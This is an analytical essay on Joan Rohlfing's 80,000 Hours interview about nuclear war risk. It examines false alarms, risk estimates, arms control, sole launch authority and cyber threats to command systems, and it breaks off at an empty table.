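# Joan Rohlfing's 80,000 Hours interview on avoiding catastrophic nuclear blunders

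## The interview and Rohlfing's estimate of the risk

Episode 125 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, published on 29 March 2022, is an interview with Joan Rohlfing about how a nuclear war might start and what could prevent one. Rohlfing was then president and chief operating officer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. 80,000 Hours gives advice on careers that might do a great deal of good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to work out where money and effort help most. Rohlfing's main claim is that nuclear war is more likely to begin through a blunder (an accident, false information or a misjudgement) than through a well-informed decision to start one. She estimates the risk of nuclear war at about half a percent a year.

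She came to this view from inside the system she criticises. According to her NTI biography, Rohlfing began her career in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where she worked on strategic forces policy. She then joined the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, held senior posts in the Energy Department under President Clinton, and advised the American ambassador in New Delhi in 1999–2000, after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. She was on the team that designed NTI in 2000 and became its president in 2010. She stepped down in June 2025, according to NTI's (2025) announcement of Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army, as its new president and chief executive. Rohlfing has since co-founded Triastron, a company that builds technology to prevent nuclear war.

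The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded NTI, which tries to carry out its ideas as well as publish them. For example, it put up $50 million towards a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that the International Atomic Energy Agency owns and manages. The bank was meant to give countries with reactors less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

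The interviewer, Rob Wiblin (2022), then head of research at 80,000 Hours, opens the episode with a condensed recording of a talk that Rohlfing gave at an effective altruism conference in London in October 2021. The interview follows, recorded on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The half-percent figure comes from the talk, so it predates the invasion, and Rohlfing revises it in the interview.

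### Why she expects a blunder

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that no rational leader would strike. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, so the United States spreads its strategic weapons over a triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a government monitors these weapons and orders their use. Rohlfing dates the strategy of deterrence to about 1950, when its designers saw no technical defence against nuclear weapons and settled for making the consequences of using them worse.

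Rohlfing says deterrence depends on leaders being rational and having accurate information, and on a system of thousands of weapons and hundreds of thousands of people never failing. She thinks nobody can rely on any of these conditions. She adds that the designers of deterrence had two powers and slow bombers in mind, whereas nine states now have nuclear weapons and some are building hypersonic missiles.

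Rohlfing fears a "global catastrophic nuclear event", meaning a large exchange whose severe and lasting effects could disrupt the course of civilisation or threaten its survival. The definition sets no number of deaths or warheads, which makes her probability harder to compare with other people's estimates. She describes four ways the system might fail. The first is an accident, caused by human error or a broken component. The second is nuclear terrorism, which she thinks could not disrupt civilisation by itself but might set off a larger exchange between states. The third is an irrational leader acting rashly. The fourth is a leader miscalculating because of a false picture of events, which she considers the failure most likely to end in catastrophe. Her example in the talk is a cyberattack on the system's digital parts. The categories overlap, since a faulty component can also mislead a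 leader.

Rohlfing argues that preventing blunders should come first. A deliberate nuclear attack would not be rational for any leader, so she considers its probability "pretty low" and concludes that most of the remaining danger lies in error. Strengthening deterrence does not reduce that danger, because deterrence only addresses deliberate attack.

Rohlfing explains why colleagues she respects disagree by borrowing a contrast from Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar who in the early 1990s studied accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. According to high-reliability theory, good design, redundancy and training can keep a hazardous organisation safe indefinitely. According to normal accident theory, very complex, tightly linked systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. Rohlfing sides with normal accident theory, and says that each view has supporters among senior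 people in the military and the civilian nuclear establishment.

The defenders' best evidence is that more than 70 years have passed without a nuclear war. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that record would be likely if Rohlfing's estimate is right and also if the true risk is a tenth as large. If the risk had been exactly her half a percent in each of the 72 years between the first Soviet test in 1949 and her talk, the chance of getting through all of them without a nuclear war would have been 0.995^72, or about 70%. The record does count against much higher figures, since at 3% a year that chance is only about one in nine.

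Wiblin also asked her about the argument that the American arsenal is too small to deter an attack. In "The Math Is Bad for MAD" (mutually assured destruction), Norman Haller and Peter Pry argue for a larger one because Russia or China could destroy most American missiles in their silos, spare Washington, and then threaten American cities if the president retaliated. Rohlfing replied that the submarines would survive, and that no leader could be confident enough of destroying everything to take that risk. She called the American deterrent "extremely robust" and questioned whether the country needs land-based missiles at all. Her complaint is that deterrence leaves other routes to war open, not that it fails to deter.

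### Is deliberate use really so unlikely?

That depends on what counts as deliberate. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), Matthew Bunn, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, agrees that deterrence makes a rational decision to begin a nuclear war hard to imagine. But he lists six incentives for a leader to use nuclear weapons first. The leader may believe that an attack is coming, or that the adversary is about to gain a dangerous capability. The leader may think nuclear use is necessary to save the state, the regime or an important ally, or sufficient to win a very important offensive victory. The leader may also see it as a way to coerce an adversary, or fear losing the weapons unless they are used at once. Bunn notes that states have planned or considered actions for each of these reasons.

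Some of his cases are close to Rohlfing's blunders, because the attack that the leader expects may not be coming. But in others, a leader who faces a devastating defeat might judge, without being misinformed, that one small nuclear strike is better than losing, provided the other side can be deterred from a devastating reply. Rohlfing's premise seems right about an all-out attack on a country that can retaliate, but it is much less certain for limited nuclear use.

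Eight months after the interview, American officials were worrying about deliberate nuclear use. Bunn reports that US agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who also gives 50% but on the condition that Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Both estimates are conditional, and the overall chance was lower. In October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) put the probability that Russia would use any type of nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Russia did not, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast. Still, the estimates suggest that both officials and forecasters took the risk of deliberate use seriously.

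The largest survey on the question gives Rohlfing partial support. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They distinguished three kinds of detonation outside testing. A deliberate detonation follows a decision made on accurate information, an inadvertent one follows a mistaken belief that the country is under attack, and an accidental one happens without any order from leaders. For the period to 2030, the specialists' median estimates were 1.0% for a deliberate detonation, 1.3% for an inadvertent one and 1.0% for an accidental one. The inadvertent and accidental estimates together exceed the deliberate one, as Rohlfing would expect, but the specialists disagreed so widely that the small differences mean little. The superforecasters'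 medians were 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which makes a deliberate detonation five times as likely as an inadvertent one.

Williams and colleagues also asked how much each kind of detonation would raise the risk of a catastrophe. The median specialist would quadruple their forecast after a deliberate detonation, triple it after an inadvertent one, and leave it unchanged after an accidental one. This evidence doesn't settle whether blunder or intention poses the greater risk, and the people with the best forecasting records lean towards disagreeing with Rohlfing.

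Rohlfing can defend the claim that hardly anyone would choose a large nuclear exchange, but her own example from the interview suggests that the case is weaker for saying nobody would choose the first explosion. She imagines Russia starting a war with NATO by seizing a corridor through Poland or Lithuania to Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic. One side fires a low-yield nuclear weapon as a warning shot, and the other, which cannot tell a warhead's yield when the missile is launched, replies with something larger. This catastrophe begins with a deliberate choice and grows through misjudgement. Similarly, participants in the workshops behind *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* considered crises with Russia, China and North Korea, and generally agreed that the adversary would most probably cross the nuclear threshold with a test or a demonstration.

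### Half a percent a year

In the talk Rohlfing puts the risk of a global catastrophic nuclear event at about 0.5% a year, calls this very conservative, and says that it comes to 40% over the 79 years left in the century. The 40% is simple addition: 79 × 0.5% = 39.5%. Addition overstates the result, because it counts again the futures in which a catastrophe has already happened, and after 200 years it would reach 100%. The correct method multiplies the chances of getting through each year and subtracts the product from one:

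1 − 0.995^79 ≈ 0.33

Her annual rate therefore implies a risk of about 33% by 2100, if the rate stays constant. The slip does not weaken her argument much, because a one-in-three chance of a civilisational disaster is hardly more acceptable than a two-in-five chance.

In *AMA* (2021), a written question-and-answer session held on the Effective Altruism Forum that December, a reader asked Rohlfing what data lay behind her half-percent estimate. She answered that any such probability is "of necessity, a judgment call". An engineer can calculate how often a machine will fail from data on its performance, but nobody can do that, she wrote, for a system with so many weapons, people and digital parts, under politics that keep changing. Her judgement drew on her years inside the system, the record of accidents and faulty warnings (one of which she had experienced directly), weak points in the military's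 culture of control, and her knowledge of great-power politics. The half percent was an average, and in some years she would put the risk much higher.

It is hard to tell how much higher she thought the risk was. In the same December answer, with Russian forces massing on Ukraine's border, she thought the risk of use had risen perhaps "by as much as a factor of 10". On the day of the invasion, she told Wiblin that she would double the odds "at a minimum". If the tenfold figure is a ceiling and the doubling a floor, the two are compatible, and her estimate for early 2022 is between 1% and 5% a year. It is still odd that she gave the higher figure before the invasion. This may be partly because she uses "nuclear use" and "major nuclear event" interchangeably, although the use of a single low-yield weapon would count only as the former.

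A third statement is inconsistent with the others. It comes from the question session after the London talk, which the podcast omits but *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global* (2021) includes. The chair asked whether the annual risk was now as high as at its Cold War peaks, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and Rohlfing said it was "at least as high". President Kennedy's guess in 1962, which Bunn cites, was a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, more than 60 times the half percent Rohlfing had given minutes earlier. Kennedy may have guessed far too high, or Rohlfing may have meant that conditions were as dangerous (she mentioned nine nuclear states, new technologies and public inattention), not that the probability was equal. Her comparison with the Cuban crisis is best read as a warning rather than an estimate.

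Shortly before the interview, Rohlfing and a core group of NTI staff each wrote down the probability of a major nuclear event by the end of the century, without seeing one another's answers. Rohlfing's estimate was by far the lowest, and many of the others were 90% to 95%. Over the 79 years she used, those higher estimates imply a risk of roughly 3% to 4% a year, six or seven times her baseline. A rate that high is hard to reconcile with the absence of such an event since 1949, unless the danger has risen a great deal. The sample was also small and not neutral, since everyone in it worked at an organisation that exists to reduce nuclear risk.

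Other forecasts are mostly lower, though few are for the same event. In March 2022, Samotsvety (2022) combined eight forecasters' estimates and put the chance of any nuclear warfare between Russia and NATO at 0.067% for the coming month, or about 0.8% a year. They expected the crisis to cool, so the annual figure reflects the risk in that month more than the risk over the whole year. They gave an 18% chance that such warfare would escalate to a strike on central London, which suggests a much lower probability for the kind of war Rohlfing has in mind. Williams and colleagues asked about the chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045. They also summarise a 2022 tournament whose participants forecast the chance of nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity. The annual rates in the table assume a constant risk.

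| Estimate | Event | Stated probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohlfing, October 2021 | Global catastrophic nuclear event | 0.5% a year | 0.5% |
| Rohlfing to Wiblin, February 2022 | Major nuclear event | At least double | 1% or more |
| NTI colleagues, February 2022 | Major nuclear event by 2100 | 90–95% | 3–4% |
| Samotsvety, March 2022 | Any Russia–NATO nuclear warfare | 0.067% a month | 0.8% |
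| Tournament specialists, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Specialists in Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Over 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters in Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Over 10 million killed by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

Rohlfing's rate, carried forward from 2024 to 2045, gives 10%. This is twice the median specialist's answer and ten times the median superforecaster's. The gap is probably wider than that, because an event that disrupts civilisation would usually have to kill more than 10 million people. But she is no outlier. The middle half of the specialists ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and 10% falls inside it. (It is also exactly what the median member of the American public said.)

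Newer figures add little. The Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), presented at Harvard that October, gave the same 5% and 1%, evidently from the same survey. Bunn remarks in his 2026 slides that even a 1-in-1,000 annual chance adds up over the long term, but he offers that number as an illustration. An annual chance of that size would come to about 8% over 79 years.

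None of these numbers should be treated as precise. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* reports that the highest of eight forecasters' March 2022 estimates for London was about four million times the lowest. Rohlfing's concern is still worth taking seriously, because even at the superforecasters' rate, a tenth of hers, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of the century is around 4%.

### The treaties that have gone

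When a listener asked how the risk had changed over the previous decade, Rohlfing pointed to the collapse of arms control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear-armed states to disarm. That treaty is still in force but under strain, and the agreements between Washington and Moscow have fared worse.

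The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred both sides from building nationwide missile defences. The reasoning was that if one side could shoot down half of the incoming missiles, the other would build twice as many. The United States withdrew in 2002, and Rohlfing linked that decision to Russia's later work on hypersonic missiles that fly under such defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles of medium range. Russia violated it, and the Trump administration left it. That left New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In February 2022 it had four years to run and could not be extended again, and she said the two countries had to come up with a successor.

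New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, observed that the United States and Russia had no bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. They mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if Washington did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article published in August, six months after the treaty expired, the Americans wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and no dialogue was under way. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported his further claim that the United States had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back into service and refit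 some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. This is one party's version, published in a Russian state outlet. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday".

Rohlfing was right about the treaties, but it is harder to say whether their loss makes a blunder more likely. A cap on warheads does not prevent a false alarm. Rohlfing draws an indirect connection: without limits the two sides race, and the race produces faster weapons and a less stable balance. Many of the more worried respondents to Williams and colleagues' survey also cited the weakening of arms control. But Williams and colleagues caution that someone who would lower their forecast after a new agreement may see the agreement as a sign of better relations, not as the thing that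 reduces the risk. Similarly, the lapse of the treaties could be a sign of worse relations and not itself a cause of higher risk.

The closest thing to a replacement so far is a joint declaration that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries.

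## False warnings, minutes to decide and one person's authority

Rohlfing worries most about a blunder that starts when a leader wrongly believes missiles are on their way. In the United States, that mistake becomes a nuclear war only if sensors report an attack, officers judge that the report may be real, someone tells the president, the president orders retaliation, and crews launch missiles that nobody can call back. The time pressure comes mostly from launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed.

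### From the sensors to the order

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee and described the first steps in detecting an attack in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile itself. A real attack should register on both. But the satellites also picked up similar heat from other sources on the ground and in the atmosphere, because their sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Faulty equipment also generated false data, perhaps two or three times a year according to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system.

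Officers at four command posts then compared what they could see. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began preparing aircraft to escape. Only the next level, a "missile attack conference", included the president, and by October 1980 nobody had called one. Four alarms had led to threat assessment conferences since the start of 1979. Their causes were a falling piece of rocket, simulated data, a Soviet training exercise and a faulty computer chip.

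Officers can make a mistake by believing a false report or dismissing a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the faulty chip so well could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. Simply telling officers to be more sceptical is therefore risky.

The falling rocket shows how little time is left when a warning does reach senior officials. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that day that a radar on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the experience made him wonder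 how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained.

Rohlfing told Wiblin that a lucky president would have at most ten minutes to decide, and then spoke of five to seven. These figures fit an attack by land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. If detection takes two minutes, assessment takes eight, and reaching the president and launching the American missiles take another ten (this last figure is a guess), the president has ten minutes to decide, and any delay would shorten that. But Rohlfing's figures are optimistic for an attack by submarines close to the coast. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives a total warning time of three to seven minutes for the radar system that watched for such launches in the 1960s. With so little warning, a president might have no time to decide.

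The president has sole authority at the fourth step, so nobody else has to agree, even if the president is irrational or misinformed. Nobody can correct the mistake after the last step, because commanders cannot recall a missile the way they can recall a bomber.

### The alarm of 9 November 1979

Wiblin and Rohlfing both use the "training tape" as their example of a false warning. On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. There were 1,400 missiles on the screens, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles.

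The fullest official account is a report to Carter from his defence secretary, Harold Brown, which Odom (1979) prepared for the president in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within a minute officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. The officers held a threat assessment conference and concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the moment the data appeared.) They saw no need for the conference that would have included the president. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Carter was not on board. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

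The National Security Archive calls the story that someone loaded the wrong tape a distortion. By its account, software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

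It is also unclear whether the most famous part of the story happened that day. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive's 2012 history dates the call to 9 November. But the article excerpted in Chorus.fm's *World War Three, by Mistake* gives the first number as 220 and attributes the false warning to a defective chip, which would place the call in June 1980.

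Brzezinski's three telephone calls more likely came during the June alarm than the November one. Hart and Goldwater put the start of the 3 June 1980 alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The faulty chip was randomly replacing zeros with 2s, which would produce numbers like 220 and 2,200. The National Security Archive's later posting also quotes Odom as saying he had monitored the June conference call "last night" and found it "eerie". Three calls would also be hard to fit into the six or eight minutes of the November alarm. This evidence doesn't prove the date, and Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him. Still, Rohlfing is probably merging two alarms when she recalls that the training tape got people out of bed in the middle of the night.

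Brown told Carter that the November alarm was reassuring because people had caught the error, and that a new rule about connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Seven months later, the 46-cent chip produced another false attack by a different route. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Supporters of high-reliability theory can point out that officers stopped both alarms well short of the president. Supporters of normal accident theory can reply that fixing one fault did not prevent the next, and that neither alarm happened during a confrontation with Moscow. I think the second argument is stronger, because a system that works in calm conditions has not yet been tested in the conditions Rohlfing is worried about.

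### Why more Petrovs would not be enough

An audience member asked Rohlfing whether effective altruists should try to get into positions like Stanislav Petrov's. Wiblin described Petrov as the official who "decided not to retaliate" against a false alarm, but Petrov had no authority to retaliate. He was a lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre for Soviet warning satellites, and his job was to assess warnings and pass them on. On 26 September 1983 the satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov suspected a false alarm and waited for corroboration, which never came. The satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds.

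His decision therefore belongs to the second step of the sequence. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and the Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. He kept a false warning from reaching the people who could have started a war, and he may have prevented one.

Rohlfing answered that nobody can count on having a Petrov in the right place at the right moment. She said the officers who made such judgements were all resisting their training, and that armed forces weed out people who do that. Wiblin added that if most launch officers were unwilling to fire, the government would redesign the system, perhaps by automating it. A partial precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system that could launch a semi-automatic strike if, for example, nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. But the Soviet Union built it out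 of fear that an American strike would kill its leaders, not because it distrusted its officers.

Rohlfing's claim about resisters doesn't fit the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The officers who rejected those warnings were following procedures that required them to compare one source with another. Good procedures can do some of what she credits to disobedience, if there is time to follow them.

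### The same alarm in a crisis

Wiblin suggested that officers who would calmly look for an error in quiet times might feel they had to respond at once during a war in Europe. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event after new evidence, shows how large this effect can be. If A is an attack and W is a warning, then:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

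Suppose, for illustration, that the system has a 99% chance of giving a warning if there is an attack and a 0.1% chance of giving one on a day without an attack. Suppose also that a second, independent sensor would miss a real attack 1% of the time and would show nothing on 99% of days without one.

| Probability of an attack | Calm day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
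| After the warning | 0.1% | 50% |
| After the second sensor shows nothing | 0.001% | 1% |

The warning is equally reliable in both columns, but on a calm day it is almost certainly false, while in the crisis it is as likely to be true as not. The second sensor lowers the chance that the crisis warning is true to 1%, which is why a few more minutes can matter so much. Even 1% might frighten a president who believes that waiting means losing the missiles.

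The second check can also fail. On 14 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If a computer had shown a false attack that night, the sensors would have detected real missiles. Sagan argues that the false alarms of 1979–80 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet tests or serious political tension. Bunn, citing Sagan, adds that accidents are more likely both to happen and to escalate in a crisis.

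In Rohlfing's Kaliningrad scenario, a low-yield warning shot draws a larger reply. She thought Russia might get help from Belarus, and that NATO might be unable to defend the Baltic states with conventional forces. She is right that nobody can see a warhead's yield at launch, but this matters most if the other side feels it must reply before the warhead lands. A single missile could not destroy the American arsenal, so a president who saw only one could wait to find out what it was, but several launches at once would be much harder to interpret.

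Russia has not tried to seize a corridor to Kaliningrad and is still fighting in Ukraine. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, which makes the Baltic states somewhat easier to reinforce. That makes a war over the corridor less likely, but interpreting a launch would pose the same problem in any other war.

### Do vulnerable silos call for more weapons?

Haller and Pry see the same weakness in the land-based missiles as Rohlfing does but draw the opposite conclusion. PJ Media's *Don't Look Now, But There's a Nuclear Nightmare A-Brewing* (2021), a sympathetic commentary, stresses that the United States has 400 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each, while Russia's new Sarmat missile can carry 10 to 15. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each silo, 80 missiles with ten warheads apiece could cover all 400, so the attacker would use far fewer missiles than it destroyed. In Haller and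 Pry's scenario, the attacker threatens American cities after a strike of this kind. They want a larger arsenal that is also better protected, with some missiles on mobile carriers.

Rohlfing objected that this treats deterrence as a numbers game. (Pry might have disputed that, since he had complained in *The Real Nuclear Balance* (2020) of an "obsessive focus" on counting weapons.) She added that the scenario needs several unlikely things to be true together. The attacker would have to find the submarines at sea, missile defences would have to work, and most Americans would have to survive hundreds of nuclear explosions in the middle of the country. She saw no evidence for the first two and called the third fanciful. She also could not imagine the public accepting mobile missiles on the highways.

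The United States could retaliate with its submarines, but a president might not want to, knowing that the cities would be next. This is the stronger part of Haller and Pry's argument, but more missiles would not solve the problem, because the president would face the same choice with a larger arsenal. In a letter published in Marginal Revolution's *Where to put your nuclear arsenal* (2021), a reader similarly accepts that deterrence looks weak once a surprise attack has happened, but doubts that hardening and building more would help. The attacker's uncertainty protects the United States here, and Wiblin thought that a leader would gamble on such an attack only if a nuclear war already seemed imminent.

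Rohlfing doesn't see land-based missiles as a necessary backup, because she would put bombers on alert at their runways if submarines ever became easy to find. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) also argued in *The End of Overkill?*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that American security does not require all three parts of the triad.

In the same exchange she called deterrence "very robust", although in her October 2021 talk she had called it "risky by design". The two statements are compatible if the risk comes from blunders, and keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes may increase both the robustness and the risk. But she also argued in the talk that nobody can count on leaders being rational and well informed. If so, deterrence against deliberate attack is less robust than she told Wiblin. To be consistent, she would have to make the weaker claim that it is robust against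 leaders who are thinking clearly.

### Her remedies and what became of them

Rohlfing hoped that the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy then in preparation, would adopt several changes. The least controversial was a fail-safe review, in which the government would look for ways that false information or bad intelligence could lead it into nuclear war. In her December 2021 forum session she proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct one. The main objection is that an institution may judge itself too leniently. After the 1979 alarm Brown concluded that the system was "fundamentally sound", and Sagan thinks defence officials have been reluctant to learn from such failures. Congress did order an independent review, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. An American review cannot, however, repair Russia's warning system.

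Her second proposal was to end sole authority by requiring the president to consult other senior officials. Opponents say Congress cannot constitutionally tell the commander-in-chief which weapons to use. Supporters reply that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and that starting a nuclear war surely falls under that power. This reply is strongest for first use, where there is time to consult. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war, but Congress has not passed it.

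Such a law would restrain a reckless president, but it would do little about a false alarm, because a president who believes that missiles are coming would see a launch as retaliation. Rohlfing recognised that a second opinion would be most valuable just when there is no time to find the defence secretary. Shared authority can prevent the kind of blunder she warns about only if the president has longer to decide.

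A "sole purpose" declaration would say that American nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear use by others. The strongest objection is that allies may want the United States to keep the threat of nuclear use against an overwhelming conventional, chemical or biological attack. An adversary might also disbelieve the promise. If Russia or China did believe it, they would have less reason to interpret an ambiguous warning as an American first strike, which could reduce the risk of a blunder on their side. Rohlfing correctly expected the administration to reject the declaration. In its review, published in October 2022, the administration judged both sole purpose and a promise of no first use too risky, but kept sole purpose as a long-term goal.

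Dropping the land-based missiles would do the most to give a president more time to decide, since they are the weapons a president would lose by waiting. Their defenders argue that they force an enemy to launch a huge attack on the American heartland, which makes attacking less attractive. Rohlfing called this the "nuclear sponge" argument and said people in Montana or Wyoming might not like it. The missiles also guard against a breakthrough in finding submarines.

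A separate argument for being able to launch silo-based missiles promptly is that an attacker who expects to hit empty silos gains little by striking first. Hart and Goldwater also warned that submarine-launched missiles could quickly destroy many of the sensors and command posts that a later response would depend on. But their warning supports making command and control harder to destroy as well as launching early. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought that safeguards had weakened once planners adopted the option of launching under attack in the late 1970s, because planners no longer insisted on the same confirmation that an attack was real.

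The 2022 review kept the land-based missiles and their planned replacement, the Sentinel. It also kept the ability to launch during an attack, but said that the United States did not rely on doing so. That policy is somewhat reassuring, but a president under pressure would still have the option. The United States has since moved further from the smaller role for nuclear weapons that Rohlfing wanted. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, published in September 2026, notes that President Trump has told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, although it is unclear what he meant.

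## Cyberattacks, artificial intelligence and monitoring

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, but someone could cause one on purpose. Rohlfing told Wiblin that a cyberattack on nuclear weapons is "one of the most likely pathways to nuclear use". Nuclear forces contain thousands of digital components, and not all of them come from secure factories. Keeping a system off the internet does not fully protect it. She cites the cyberattack that caused many of Iran's uranium centrifuges to fail, although they had no internet connection.

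Rohlfing fears that a cyber intrusion could lead to nuclear use even if no hacker launches a missile. In her December 2021 forum session, she described an intrusion into a country's nuclear command and control during a tense confrontation. The country's leaders might not know who was responsible or what the intruder wanted, and might respond with nuclear weapons. Even spying could look like preparation for an attack. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) argued that states have reasons to break into one another's nuclear command systems, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to help disable weapons in wartime. An intruder who was caught would struggle to prove that it was only gathering intelligence.

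### What the Defense Science Board found

Rohlfing's main evidence is the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The Board gives the secretary of defense independent advice, and a 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study. In Rohlfing's summary, "we have to assume that our nuclear forces may already be compromised", and there is no technical solution.

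Rohlfing's point about technical solutions is close to what the Board wrote. The Board found no technical approach that would fully protect the Defense Department against a determined adversary, and tests can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that a system is secure. It still thought the department could manage the risk, much as navies had contained German submarines and airlines had made flying safer without eliminating the danger.

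Rohlfing's claim that nuclear forces may already be compromised goes further than the Board's main finding about them, which was that nobody had assessed most nuclear systems end to end against the most capable attackers. The Board's first recommendation was that Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, should be made to ensure that the weapons and their communications would work during such an attack. Rohlfing's wording matches a 2018 NTI study, where it is an assumption that governments should work under rather than a finding.

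The Board worried that American nuclear weapons might fail when the president needed them, whereas Rohlfing worries that leaders will use them by mistake. The Board therefore wanted to strengthen deterrence, with nuclear retaliation as the last resort against a catastrophic cyberattack. According to Federal News Network, a 2017 follow-up likewise called for strike systems that would survive the most advanced cyberattack, and advised against making new nuclear systems "networked by default". Making the weapons more reliable would do little to prevent the mistakes Rohlfing fears, and threatening a nuclear reply to a cyberattack adds another way for a nuclear war to start.

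### Four scenarios

*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) reported the work of a group that NTI had convened two years earlier. The former American energy secretary Ernest Moniz, the former British defence secretary Des Browne and Sam Nunn chaired the group. Its members included Rohlfing and Scott Sagan, as well as a former head of Strategic Command and a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group met twice and considered four scenarios.

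| Failure | What might follow | Evidence that it could happen |
|---|---|---|
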